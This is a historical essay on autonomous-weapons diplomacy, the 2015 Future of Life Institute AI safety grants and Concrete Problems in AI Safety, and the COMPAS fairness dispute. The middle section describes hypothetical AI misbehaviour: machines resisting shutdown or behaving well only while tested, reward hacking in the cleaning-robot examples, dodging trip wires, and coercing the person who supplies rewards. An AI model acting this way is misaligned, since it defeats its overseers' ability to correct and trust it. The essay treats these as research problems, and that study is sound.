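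Some governments object that the law of war does not require human control. The law requires attackers to distinguish civilians from fighters and to avoid excessive harm to civilians, and these governments argue that attackers may do so by any means. The United States has argued that human judgment and control are useful ways to comply with the law but are not legally required. Austria, Pakistan and the International Committee of the Red Cross reply that the requirement is implicit. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, report that in 2025 most governments in the UN talks accepted a compromise phrase, "context-appropriate human control and judgment". The phrase made agreement easier because it lets the amount of control depend on the circumstances. Rosert and Sauer, who favour regulation, concede that meaningful human control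 is not yet a binding principle of the law, and that improved machines might one day comply with the existing rules as well as remotely operated weapons do. If they do, the case for human control will need a basis other than accuracy.

A more practical objection concerns weapons that armed forces already use. At least 89 militaries have air-defence systems, which can identify, track and shoot down aircraft and missiles. In *Meaning-less Human Control*, Bode and Watts (2021) catalogued 28 such systems and examined accidents involving four of them. They concluded that operators had gone from controlling the weapons to passively supervising them, and that their remaining job was small but "impossibly complex". An operator may have seconds to decide whether to overrule a machine whose reasoning they cannot see. Bode and Watts argue that, over decades of this practice, armed forces have quietly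 come to accept a weaker standard of control than diplomats have been trying to write down.

Their cases include Iran Air Flight 655, which the American cruiser Vincennes shot down in 1988, killing all 290 people on board. The crew believed the airliner was a fighter descending towards them, although the ship's automated system had correctly recorded that it was climbing. This could support Bode and Watts, since the crew had formal control but could not use it well under pressure, but it could equally support Arkin's view that people are the unreliable part. The four cases also come from systems that had failed, so they cannot show how often human supervision works.

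Bode and Watts want to keep the phrase "meaningful human control" and have international law specify three conditions for it: operators must understand how the system selects targets and where it is weak, know enough about the situation, and be able to question the machine's judgment. The engineer Mary Cummings argues that humans make too many mistakes when they work with automation, and that engineers should instead certify machines for tasks they do better than people. Certification would need reliable tests, but engineers do not yet have established methods for finding both the wrong actions an autonomous system takes and the right ones it misses.

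Rosert and Sauer criticized the campaign's strategy for too closely copying the campaigns that won bans on blinding lasers in 1995 and anti-personnel landmines in 1997. Those campaigns had simple messages (blinding is cruel, and mines maim civilians). Doctors could describe the injuries, and photographers could show the victims. Autonomy, by contrast, is a function that engineers can add to almost any weapon. It leaves no characteristic wound, and an autonomous drone may look the same as one with a pilot on the ground. The name "killer robots" got attention, but it also evoked the Terminator, which helped opponents dismiss the subject as science fiction.

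Rosert and Sauer recommended three changes. The campaign should argue that leaving life-and-death decisions to machines violates human dignity, rather than that machines cannot distinguish civilians from combatants. It should ask for a positive duty to maintain human control instead of a ban. And it should press for majority voting in the CCW, where a single country can block any decision. Copying earlier campaigns had nevertheless worked well enough to start the talks. The campaign had also begun to change before they published. Its treaty proposals in November 2019 already treated meaningful human control as a legal requirement.

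The choice of argument also affects what researchers might study. If the problem is that a robot cannot recognise a civilian, better recognition is a solution, and a laboratory can work on it with the military's approval. A duty to keep people in control instead calls for work on interfaces, training and the speed at which a weapon operates. The argument from dignity may leave engineers no option except refusing to work on the weapons.

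### What the ban left to others

Campaigners for a ban have to explain why a weapon is unacceptable, but they have less reason to work out how anyone would check that countries had given it up. Governments have repeatedly asked whether a ban on autonomous weapons could be verified. Inspectors can count landmines, but they would learn almost nothing from looking at the outside of a drone that can switch between remote and autonomous operation. They might need access to its software and to records of what its operator did, which the country that owns it would have good reasons to keep secret. Even after an inspection, the country could install different software the next day.

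UNIDIR raised several other questions in 2014 that the campaign's demand did not answer:

- Suppose a rule lets a submarine operate autonomously for only two days. How could anyone confirm that it had stopped if it was out of radio contact?
- How can a commander keep control when an enemy jams the link to a weapon, which is exactly when autonomy is most useful?
- What happens when both sides have weapons that react faster than people can follow?
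- A soldier who breaks the law can face punishment. No machine works perfectly, so would a machine that obeys the law 99% of the time be legal, and who would face the consequences of the other 1%?

Predictability is another difficult problem, because a weapon that behaves reliably at sea may do something unexpected in a city, where it meets many more kinds of objects. UNIDIR added that predicting what a system will do is different from predicting the consequences. For example, a drone might fire at a lorry as its designer intended and set off an explosion in the building next to it.

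These are questions for people who test software, design secure records and study how operators behave. The campaign made some of these questions more urgent, but a demand for prohibition gives little guidance on how to answer them or on how to handle weapons that would remain legal. In the UN talks, support has grown for a two-part approach that would forbid autonomous weapons that cannot comply with the laws of war and restrict the rest. Most of the technical work would then concern the restricted weapons.

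### Digital dehumanisation and the talks of 2026

The campaign, which now calls itself Stop Killer Robots, has widened its subject to include "digital dehumanisation", its term for the way automated systems reduce people to data and then act on the data in ways that harm them. The website that carries Stop Killer Robots' *RevCon Press release Sat 21st* lists this among the campaign's main issues, together with the danger that autonomous weapons will reinforce racial discrimination. The term fits Rosert and Sauer's advice to talk about dignity. The argument against reducing people to data applies to border cameras as well as drones, so it also connects the campaign to critics of police surveillance and automated welfare decisions, whose concerns have more to do with AI ethics than with arms control.

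The talks in Geneva have stayed much narrower, dealing mainly with the laws of war. Governments have spent years on definitions. Some, including India and Japan, want to cover only weapons that identify, select and attack targets, while others think including the word "identify" would exclude too many weapons. After eight years of debate, a conference in December 2021 ended without agreement to negotiate a treaty. Kahn (2021), in *The world just blew a 'historic opportunity' to stop killer robots*, named the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, India and Israel among the opponents. Two years later, governments gave a group of experts until 2026 to draft "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (quoted in Automated Decision Research, *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE*, 2026).

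The group finished in the early hours of 5 September 2026. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) welcomed the statement in the group's report that compliance with international law requires human control and judgment. But the United States and Russia had insisted on removing references to ethics, to design and development, and to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. This left the general principle of human control without most of the properties that an engineer could try to test. Only a year earlier, Calvert had described a consensus that autonomous weapons must at least be "predictable, reliable and transparent".

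They also dropped a requirement for people to review AI-selected targets, according to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), which cites the Washington Post. Tan (2026), in *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*, summarises the same investigation for the Chinese news agency Xinhua. The United States and Russia each brought about ten lawyers to a closed meeting, and smaller delegations could not keep up with their changes. Meanwhile, the Pentagon was rewriting its directive on autonomous weapons, which contained several provisions similar to those removed from the UN text. President Trump had ordered the revision in June, and the government had not published it by late September.

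Support for new rules has still grown. In late October, 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on the subject (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). By the middle of the CCW's review conference in November, the campaign counted 98 in favour of a legally binding agreement (Stop Killer Robots, *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). But the CCW decides by consensus, so a large majority is not enough. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), written for an advocacy group that wants a treaty, describes the last night in detail. Russia would not accept the word "negotiate". At about two in the morning, the draft still contained a promise to negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the mention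 of prohibitions and restrictions was gone.

Governments agreed on 21 November to spend two more years on the text. The conference's president, Julien Thöni, told AFP in *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) that the work should establish which weapons the laws of war forbid and which ones countries can merely regulate. Stop Killer Robots called this mandate "watered-down". Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, called it a "significant achievement" in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), but acknowledged that people could see the glass as half empty. The mandate leaves open whether the result will be legally binding, and any of the convention's 128 parties can still block it.

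## From existential risk to robust and beneficial AI (2014 to 2016)

Six months before its open letter against autonomous weapons, the Future of Life Institute released one that called for research rather than a ban. More than 8,600 people signed it. Several of the people behind the letter were worried about superintelligence, but researchers could sign it without sharing that worry.

Nick Bostrom brought the subject to a wide audience in 2014 with his book *Superintelligence*. Like Omohundro, he expected highly capable machines to resist shutdown. He also argued that good behaviour in tests would prove little about a machine's safety, because a machine that was still weak but understood its situation would have reason to behave well until nobody could stop it. Bostrom concluded that people had to work out how to control highly capable machines before building one, because they might not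 survive a failure.

This argument was hard to turn into a research project, because nobody had a superintelligent machine to experiment on and the panel of AI researchers that met in 2009 had been sceptical of the idea. Over the next two years, a small group restated the problem in terms that those researchers could accept.

### The Puerto Rico conference and the letter

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute brought 79 people to San Juan, Puerto Rico, for three days of talks. According to the institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), the aim was to find research that would increase the benefits of AI while avoiding its "pitfalls". The organisers admitted no journalists, and nobody could repeat a participant's remarks without permission. According to a blog post from the time, *Slides online from The Future of AI*, they did not announce the conference until it was over.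 These conditions let computer scientists discuss losing control of AI without newspapers printing their remarks next to pictures of the Terminator. The conference's list of participants included Elon Musk, the three founders of the AI company DeepMind, and Thomas Dietterich, a prominent machine-learning researcher.

The Future of Life Institute's *2015 Annual Report* (2016) lists three main results: the open letter, a document setting out research priorities, and a $10 million donation from Musk. The heads of AI research at Facebook, IBM and Microsoft signed the letter. Musk said he was giving the money because leading researchers had agreed that AI safety was important.

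The signatories had agreed to a fairly modest goal. The letter called for AI that was "robust and beneficial", and summarized this as "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". Hardly anyone who builds software could object to that. Both a spam filter that deletes a job offer and a superintelligence that kills everyone would fail to meet this requirement. The wording made Bostrom's catastrophe an extreme case of an ordinary engineering failure, and each signatory could decide how extreme a failure to consider.

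### Verification, validity, security and control

The accompanying priorities gave researchers something more definite to work on. Their authors were Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, Daniel Dewey, who worked at Bostrom's institute in Oxford, and Max Tegmark, a physicist and the president of the Future of Life Institute. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016), in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, divided the computer science into four problems:

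- Verification: proving that a system meets its formal requirements. ("Did I build the system right?")
- Validity: making sure that a system which meets its requirements does not also do something unwanted. ("Did I build the right system?")
- Security: preventing people from tampering with the system.
- Control: keeping meaningful human control over a system once it is running. ("OK, I built the system wrong; can I fix it?")

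A verified system can still fail. A proof about a system has the form "if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the behaviour satisfies requirements ψ". Suppose engineers prove that a robot vacuum cleaner will collect as much dirt as possible in an hour (ψ) on any dry floor (φ). If the floor is wet, φ is false and the proof guarantees nothing. But even on a dry floor, the robot could satisfy ψ by repeatedly emptying its container onto the carpet and collecting the same dirt. The owner wanted a clean floor, but checking the proof would not reveal the mistake because the proof only covers ψ.

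Russell and colleagues then applied the same four headings to systems that might one day surpass people at most mental tasks. Verification now had to cover machines that rewrite their own software. This is difficult because a theorem of Kurt Gödel's implies that a sufficiently powerful formal system cannot prove its own consistency, so a machine cannot simply prove that a successor that reasons the same way is trustworthy. Validity included the problem of learning human values, since nobody knows how to write even a body of law as a mathematical function. Security included "containers" for systems that might be dangerous outside them. Control included Omohundro's argument about shutdown and the search for "corrigible" systems, which accept correction or shutdown. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute, was already working on such systems.

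This arrangement let a researcher who cared only about self-driving cars work from the same list as one who feared superintelligence, and it required very little agreement about the future. Russell and colleagues compared the research to home insurance, which is worth buying even if a fire is unlikely. They pointed out that in 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine" less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction.

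Russell and colleagues did not discuss human extinction directly. They came closest when they quoted plans for a Stanford University study, which mentioned the possibility that superintelligent systems "would threaten humanity". Some people nevertheless called the agenda "anti-AI", a description that Russell and colleagues "vigorously contest".

### Where the money went

Nearly 300 applicants asked for a total of about $105 million. On 1 July 2015 the institute named 37 winners, who were to receive about $7 million over up to three years (the individual awards listed total $6,704,830). Musk's donation provided up to $6 million for this round. The Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker that had recently made risks from AI one of its priorities, added $1,186,000.

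The new grants were a lot of money for AI safety, though not for computer science. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) put the annual budgets of MIRI and Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at about $1 million each. Spread over three years, the grants came to slightly more per year than those two budgets combined.

The Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched* includes the winners' summaries, from which the awards can be sorted by main subject. A few would fit in more than one group.

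| Main subject | Awards | Amount | Share of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting and strategy for advanced AI | 5 | $1,793,930 | 27% |
| Reliability, including verification, security and explanation | 9 | $1,560,394 | 23% |
| Human values, machine ethics and oversight | 9 | $1,464,689 | 22% |
| Law, economics, weapons and research ethics | 6 | $855,210 | 13% |
| Technical work on superintelligent, self-modifying or brain-like AI | 4 | $581,800 | 9% |
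| Workshops and education | 4 | $448,807 | 7% |

The nine awards for forecasting, strategy and technical work on advanced AI received 35% of the money. However, $1.5 million of this was a single award to Bostrom for a joint Oxford and Cambridge centre to develop policies for governments and industry. Without that award, the share falls to 17%. Fear of superintelligence had helped to raise the money, but most of the technical projects concerned existing systems or methods that would be useful for many kinds of AI. Percy Liang of Stanford, for example, received $255,160 to work on systems that can detect when their assumptions no longer hold, such as when a self-driving car encounters a natural disaster.

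Russell received the largest technical award, $342,727, for research on machines that learn what people want by watching them. This is difficult because people often fail to get what they want. For example, a machine should not infer from the persistence of cancer that people don't mind it. Bart Selman, who had chaired the sceptical 2009 panel with Eric Horvitz, received $24,950 to study whether AI could advance to superhuman abilities, and how fast. The panel had called for research on much the same question.

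None of the 37 summaries proposed work on software that discriminates between groups of people. They also included surprisingly little on deep learning, the use of large neural networks, which was already behind many of the recent advances in AI. The lack of deep learning work may have had more to do with budgets than with anyone's view of the dangers. The institute told finalists that proposals for less than $100,000 had a better chance, and some strong applicants from leading institutions withdrew. Open Philanthropy suspected that the small budgets were partly responsible.

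The film *Terminator Genisys* came out in the week of the announcement. Tegmark said that the danger with the Terminator scenario was not that it would happen, but that "it distracts from the real issues posed by future AI". He rejected that picture of the problem but still took the problem seriously, since the winners included a project on armed machines and MIRI, which received $250,000 to study how to align superintelligent systems with human interests.

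### Links to the weapons campaign

That project was Heather Roff's, and its results went directly back to the campaign. In April 2016 Article 36 took the paper *Key elements of meaningful human control* to the UN talks in Geneva, and credited its ideas to work with Roff under the institute's grant. The paper listed four elements: predictable, reliable and transparent technology; accurate information for the user; timely human judgment, with a chance to intervene; and accountability.

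The paper also gave a reason to limit where and for how long a weapon may operate. A commander who sends a drone to destroy radar vehicles within one square kilometre over the next ten minutes can get a fairly good idea of who is there. If the drone may search 100 square kilometres for a day, a school bus could arrive or the war could end during the search. A larger area and a longer time make the results less predictable and so reduce human control, at least when the surroundings are equally complex. Article 36 worried that armies would call the whole day's search a single "attack", and so satisfy the law with one human decision at the start.

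The weapons campaign had therefore defined its central demand with help from money raised largely through concern about powerful future AI. The three adjectives in the first element were still in use nine years later, when Calvert quoted them.

The second link is in a $50,000 proposal by Paul Christiano, then at the University of California, Berkeley. In his summary, he warned that an autonomous system could be dangerous if it pursued the wrong goal. Under "meaningful human control", the machine only gives advice and carries out decisions, which can ensure that every decision reflects what a human operator wants. But this becomes limiting and expensive as machines become more capable. Christiano proposed that a system should instead do what the operator would have done if involved.

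Suppose software handles 10,000 payments a day for a large company. Under Christiano's approach, the software predicts what the finance director would decide about each payment, and the director checks a few of them. Approving every payment would be safe but would take the director all day. If the company instead told the software to minimise costs and left it alone, it might stop paying the pensions. Christiano's approach can fail if the software predicts the director's decisions wrongly. It can also fail if a payment depends on a 4,000-page contract that the director cannot follow, because the software may then correctly predict a bad decision. The director would need help to judge that payment. Christiano wanted to study both problems, including oversight in domains "too complex for them to reason about unaided". Researchers now call this scalable oversight.

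The shared phrase does not show that the campaign gave Christiano the idea. Russell and colleagues had used "meaningful human control" to define one of their four priorities, citing UNIDIR's 2014 report on weapons, and had also applied it to superintelligent systems. An applicant for the grants could have picked up the phrase from them. Anyone who automates decisions will also eventually find it burdensome to have people approve each one. And Christiano used the phrase for nearly the opposite purpose. Article 36 wanted people to keep control over each attack, while Christiano was looking for a safe way to stop asking them about each decision.

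### The cleaning robot

Open Philanthropy had asked one of its advisers, Dario Amodei, to help review the applications. Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, also joined the panel that chose the winners. He argued that 11 proposals should go to the second round, and ten did. Four of those ten received grants, and Open Philanthropy believed that these four would probably have failed in the first round without him.

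A year after the awards, Amodei and five others published a paper that contained no superintelligence and a great deal of mopping. Three of the six worked at Google Brain, Google's deep-learning laboratory. Christiano was another, and his grant paid for part of his work on it. So was Jacob Steinhardt, who had won $88,050 from the same programme for a summer school. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, defined an accident as harmful behaviour that a system's designers did not intend, and sorted accidents by what had gone wrong in the design. They illustrated five problems with a robot that cleans an office:

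- Side effects: the robot knocks over a vase because that is the quickest way across the room. Its goal mentions only the cleaning.
- Reward hacking: the robot earns its reward when it sees no mess, so it closes its eyes. If its designers measure its work by how much bleach it uses, it may pour bleach down the drain.
- Scalable oversight: the robot should throw away sweet wrappers but not mobile phones. It could ask people whether each object is theirs, but they do not have time to answer every question.
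- Safe exploration: the robot should try out different ways of mopping, but must never try putting a wet mop in an electrical socket.
- Distributional shift: the robot learned to clean in a factory, and uses the same harsh chemicals in the office. It has never seen a pet before, and washes one with soap.

In the first two problems, the designers give the robot the wrong goal. In the third, they know what they want, but it is impractical to check often enough whether the robot is doing it. In the last two, the goal is right, but the robot learns badly or does harm while learning.

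These examples lead to technical questions. To limit side effects, for instance, the designers could subtract points whenever the room changes from its original state, but the robot would then have a reason to stop people from moving their own chairs. They could avoid that problem by comparing the room with how it would have looked if the robot had done nothing. But "doing nothing" is hard to define for a robot carrying a heavy box, because it may drop the box if it suddenly stops.

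Another possibility is to penalise the robot for getting into positions of influence. Researchers already had a measure called empowerment, which is the largest amount of information that an agent's choice of actions could convey about the future state of its surroundings. A robot beside a button that cuts off power to a million homes can either press it or not, so its empowerment is at most log₂ 2 = 1 bit, which is tiny. If somebody writes down everything the robot does, its empowerment is as high as it can be, although nothing important has changed. The measure fails because it tracks how precisely the robot controls its surroundings, while the designers care about how much is at stake. Amodei and colleagues had no solution, but they had described a failure that a graduate student could start working on.

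"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" suggested studying scalable oversight with Atari video games. A program would learn to play while seeing its score in only a small fraction of the games, so it would have to work out which more readily available signals, such as the game's sounds, went with a good score. It would succeed if it learned almost as quickly as a program that always saw its score. Much of the paper's section on scalable oversight came from one of Christiano's essays. Within about a year, his question about oversight had become a proposed experiment with a clear measure of success.

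### What changed in translation

Amodei and colleagues were open about leaving out the "extreme scenarios" debated in public, and cited Bostrom's book as an example of that debate. They wrote that "one need not invoke these extreme scenarios to productively discuss accidents". They thought doing so could lead to speculation that lacked precision, and cited two critics who had made that complaint. They placed Bostrom's institute and MIRI in a "futurist community", and described MIRI's work on some of the same problems as more philosophical.

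Much of Bostrom's reasoning remained, however. A machine that closes its eyes to earn its reward fails in the same way as a superintelligence that seizes control of its own reward signal, and Amodei and colleagues discussed the second case too. They also mentioned that a machine might coerce or harm a person responsible for giving it rewards.

*Concrete Problems* gave less attention to ideas that depended on a very capable machine. Russell and colleagues had treated resistance to shutdown as a main part of the control problem, but *Concrete Problems* mentioned it only once, in brackets, as an interesting problem that others were studying. It reduced Bostrom's warning about machines that behave well only during tests to a sentence about "trip wires", deliberate weaknesses that designers could plant to catch a cheating system. Amodei and colleagues noted that a sufficiently capable system might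 recognise the trap and avoid it. There was good reason to say so little about these ideas, since no system in 2016 could have done this, but it meant that the problems easiest to test on existing machines received most of the attention.

Amodei and colleagues also supported work on privacy, fairness, misuse and economic effects, and listed these as related problems, but they did not count them as accidents because they defined accidents by the designer's intention. If an office manager wants the cleaning robot to film the staff and report who takes long lunches, and it does so perfectly, that is not an accident under this definition. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) later matched three of the five problems with real-world cases and examined what the original categories failed to cover.

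In the preface to *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Andrew Critch of Berkeley and David Krueger of the University of Montreal wrote that existential risk from AI was "not a topic explicitly discussed at length in any technical research agenda" they knew of (Critch and Krueger, 2020). They reviewed five agendas from 2014 to 2018, including the 2015 priorities and *Concrete Problems*, and found no direct discussion of existential risk in any of them. Even MIRI's agenda, which had "superintelligence" in its title, referred only to enormous impact and "catastrophic damage".

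Critch and Krueger suggested several explanations. Computer scientists were not in the habit of writing about the harm their work could do. Science fiction had made the subject embarrassing. Most of the relevant research was also useful for smaller problems, so it was easier to explain with those. Critch and Krueger approved of explaining it this way because it gave researchers with different concerns a reason to collaborate, but warned that a method that works on today's systems may fail on more powerful ones, and that people might trust it anyway.

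Their own agenda is some evidence that the missing words mattered. Because they started from extinction, they had to consider deliberate misuse and races between developers, neither of which is an accident. They also noticed that most of the earlier agendas assumed one machine serving one person or group, and they asked how many people could share control of a system, including the power to stop it. One of their 29 research directions was to work out what resources a group would need to build an AI that humanity could never bring back under control, so that outsiders would know whom to inspect. It is hard to reach that question from a robot and a vase. (Critch and Krueger made omissions of their own, and said that they had neglected many social problems to keep the work focused.)

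### Would the research have happened anyway?

In 2015 Open Philanthropy already thought it fairly likely that some of the winning projects would have found money elsewhere, though it doubted that most of them would. Eighteen months into the programme, it published a more detailed assessment:

- Nine projects looked promising and would probably not have happened without the programme.
- Eight awards had gone to people or organisations in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. They were somewhat likely to have done similar work anyway.
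- At least some of the six projects on policy and strategy would probably have gone ahead too.
- About eight of the 37 had been below the cut-off when Open Philanthropy decided to contribute. Six of those had gone fairly well.

These groups may overlap, so they cannot be added up. Many of the judgments came from Dewey, who had low confidence in some of them. He was not a neutral judge, because he had co-written the priorities, helped to run the competition and later joined Open Philanthropy. Still, he had no obvious reason to exaggerate how much of the money had made little difference, so that part of the assessment is fairly believable. The nine projects, about a quarter of the total, are the best evidence that the programme changed what people studied.

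AI Impacts, a small recipient that studies when and how AI might reach human abilities, shows how hard it is to tell what difference the programme's grants made. The project had begun before it received $49,310 from the programme. Grace (2015), in *New funding for AI Impacts*, reported that it had also received $8,700 from Bostrom's institute, enough to last until September. Without the larger grant, the project might have stopped after the summer, or another donor might have stepped in.

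Open Philanthropy had also become more worried about researchers who relabel their existing work as safety research without changing it. It named nobody, and such relabelling is hard to detect from the outside because an honest extension of earlier work looks much the same. André Platzer of Carnegie Mellon University, for instance, had already used his verification software on a system that prevents aircraft collisions. He received $200,000 to make it cheaper to use on systems that include AI. There was a real need for this, but a verification expert might have done it next anyway. Some of the 43 peer-reviewed papers the programme produced in its first 18 months would therefore probably have been written without it.

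The letter may have influenced some research that the grants did not fund. An official at the National Science Foundation, a major US government funder of research, contacted Russell partly because of the letter, and Russell argued for including similar language in one of the agency's calls for proposals. Open Philanthropy had not expected academics like him to have so much influence over what government agencies asked for. It also suspected a connection between the letter and a new programme on explainable AI at DARPA, the US military's research agency, but had no specific evidence.

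## Bias, fairness and the growth of AI ethics research (from 2016)

None of the 37 projects that the Future of Life Institute funded in 2015 dealt with software that discriminates between groups of people. Less than a year later, a news story about such software started a dispute that computer scientists could formulate mathematically, and the journalists made their data freely available.

### The dispute over COMPAS

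COMPAS is a commercial score that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will commit another crime. Its developer, Northpointe, calculates it from the answers to 137 questions, none of them about race. Defendants answer some of the questions, and officials fill in the rest from criminal records.

In May 2016 the non-profit news organisation ProPublica reported that the COMPAS risk score was biased against black people. *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016) opens with two petty thefts. Brisha Borden, who was 18 and black, had tried to ride off on a child's bicycle, and COMPAS rated her at high risk of reoffending. Vernon Prater, a 41-year-old white man with convictions for armed robbery, had shoplifted some tools, and COMPAS rated him at low risk. Two years later Prater was serving eight years for breaking into a warehouse, and Borden had faced no new charges.

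Two cases prove little, so the journalists obtained the scores of everyone whom Broward County in Florida had assessed in 2013 and 2014, and matched them with later arrests. They treated a medium or high score as a warning, or "flag". ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* gives these counts for two years of follow-up:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
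| No new arrest, not flagged | 990 | 1,139 |
| No new arrest, flagged | 805 | 349 |
| New arrest, not flagged | 532 | 461 |
| New arrest, flagged | 1,369 | 505 |

Among defendants who were not arrested again, COMPAS had flagged 45% of the black defendants (805 of 1,795) and 23% of the white defendants (349 of 1,488). Among those who were arrested again, it had failed to flag 48% of the white defendants and 28% of the black defendants.

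In *Response to ProPublica*, Northpointe (since renamed Equivant) "unequivocally rejects" the charge of racial bias. Its defence relied on other figures from the same table. Of the people COMPAS flagged, 63% of the black defendants and 59% of the white ones were arrested again, so a flag predicted a new arrest about equally well for both groups.

The two sides mostly agreed about the data and disagreed about which error rates mattered. ProPublica measured how many of the people who did not reoffend had been flagged as high risk. Northpointe measured how many of the people flagged as high risk did reoffend. A defendant would care more about ProPublica's measure, while a judge who has to act on a score would care more about Northpointe's. Hamilton (2019), a legal scholar, lists the choice of error measure among the "discursive strategies" in the dispute. In that sense each measure was also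 a framing, because choosing it meant deciding who was harmed and what the remedy should be.

Neither measure covered how judges used the scores. In 2013 a Wisconsin judge, James Babler, saw Paul Zilly's COMPAS scores and rejected a plea deal that would have sent Zilly to a county jail for a year for stealing a lawnmower and some tools. Babler gave him two years in prison instead. He later reduced this to 18 months, which he said he would probably have given without the scores, so they had apparently added six months to the original sentence.

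### How both sides could be right

Whether a score can satisfy both sides depends on the base rate, p, which is the share of a group that reoffends. Suppose a group has N people. Np of them reoffend, and the score correctly flags a fraction of these, called the true positive rate. The positive predictive value, or PPV, is the share of flagged people who reoffend. For every correct flag there are therefore (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Dividing the wrong flags by the N(1 − p) people who do not reoffend gives the false positive rate:

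false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × true positive rate

Suppose a score has a PPV of 80% and a true positive rate of 80% in two groups of 100 people. In the first group, 50 people reoffend. The score correctly flags 40 of them and wrongly flags 10 others, so its false positive rate is 10 out of 50, or 20%. In the second group, 20 people reoffend. The score correctly flags 16 of them and wrongly flags 4 others, so its false positive rate is 4 out of 80, or 5%. A person who does not reoffend is four times as likely to be flagged in the first group as in the second, although the score is equally reliable in both groups by Northpointe's measure.

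The developer could equalize the false positive rates only by creating another gap between the groups. If the score wrongly flagged 16 people in the second group instead of four, both groups would have a false positive rate of 20%. But a flag in the second group would then be right only half the time, and a judge would need to know a defendant's group to know what the flag meant. The developer could instead flag fewer people in the first group, but lowering that group's false positive rate to 5% while keeping the PPV at 80% would mean missing 40 of the 50 people in it who reoffend.

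Chouldechova (2017) derived this equation in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* and applied it to ProPublica's data, in which 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants had a new arrest. The equation also gives a rough idea of how much of the gap in false positive rates comes from those base rates. COMPAS's false positive rate was 45% for black defendants and 23% for white defendants. If it had had the same PPV and true positive rate for white defendants as for black ones, its false positive rate for white defendants would have been about 27%, so the difference in base rates accounts for most of the gap.

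The gap can cause harm even when it has an explanation. Chouldechova considered a simple policy in which flagged defendants receive longer sentences. If a flag adds two years, the gap of 21 percentage points means that, among defendants who would not have reoffended, black defendants serve about five months longer on average than white defendants.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that state a probability. They considered three conditions:

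- Calibration: of the people in each group with a score of, say, 30%, 30% reoffend.
- Balance for the positive class: people who reoffend have the same average score, x, in both groups.
- Balance for the negative class: people who do not reoffend have the same average score, y, in both groups.

If a score is calibrated, the scores in a group add up to the number of people who reoffend, so Np = Npx + N(1 − p)y. Rearranging this gives y = p/(1 − p) × (1 − x). In the two groups above, y would have to equal both 1 − x and a quarter of 1 − x. This is possible only if x is 1 and y is 0, which means the score predicts every outcome perfectly. Otherwise, the three conditions can hold together only if the groups have the same base rate. Kleinberg and his co-authors also showed that approximately meeting all three conditions requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates.

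The proof holds no matter who or what produces the scores. A later survey by one of its authors, *What Should We Do when Our Ideas of Fairness Conflict?*, points out that a judge who estimated risks without a computer would face the same conflict.

One possible response is to question the base rates. ProPublica's data record arrests, which depend on what the police do as well as what the suspect did. If police arrest black people more readily for the same behaviour, part of the difference between 51% and 39% comes from the policing. A score could then be perfectly calibrated to arrests and still overstate how often black people commit crimes. The equation can't be used to detect this, because p is one of its inputs.

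### Fairness research before ProPublica

The evidence that the investigation led to some of this research is unusually clear. ProPublica's follow-up, Angwin and Larson's *Racial Bias in Criminal Risk Scores Is Mathematically Inevitable*, describes four groups of scholars who worked separately on the puzzle and all found that no score could satisfy both sides. Jon Kleinberg, a computer scientist at Cornell University, recalled of the score, "We thought, can we fix it?" He and his co-authors downloaded ProPublica's data, found that they could not, and proved why. The proof appeared online in September 2016, four months after ProPublica's original article.

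But the field predates the article. Educational testers had proved a similar conflict in the 1970s, and computer scientists were writing about "discrimination-aware data mining" by 2008. They searched records of past decisions for patterns, such as one in which being foreign made a refusal of credit much more likely. The bibliography of *Fairness-aware machine learning* (2017) lists other work from before the article, including methods for removing discrimination from a trained model. *Fair and Unbiased Algorithmic Decision Making* (2019) dates the field's rapid growth from 2012.

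*Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) had proposed a different kind of rule, under which a system must treat similar individuals similarly. A university would first need a measure of how alike any two applicants are for the purpose of admission. It could then choose whichever system served it best, as long as applicants who were close on this measure had similar chances of a place. Finding the measure is difficult because someone has to decide whether an applicant with good marks from a poor school is similar to one with excellent marks from a rich school, and people who disagree about fair admissions will disagree about that too.

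In October 2016 Moritz Hardt and two other researchers published a definition of fairness called "equality of opportunity", which matched Nancy Cole's from 1973. Their main example was credit scores, not COMPAS, so ProPublica's influence on their paper is less clear than its influence on the impossibility proof.

Even ProPublica's method had a precedent. In 2006 Kevin Whiteacre of the Salvation Army's correctional services tested a rival risk score on 532 men in a work-release programme. It wrongly classed 42.7% of the black men as high risk, compared with 27.7% of the white men. Whiteacre recommended that prisons check their own scores with a simple table of errors, which is how the journalists checked theirs ten years later. They found much the same thing, but the earlier study had attracted little attention.

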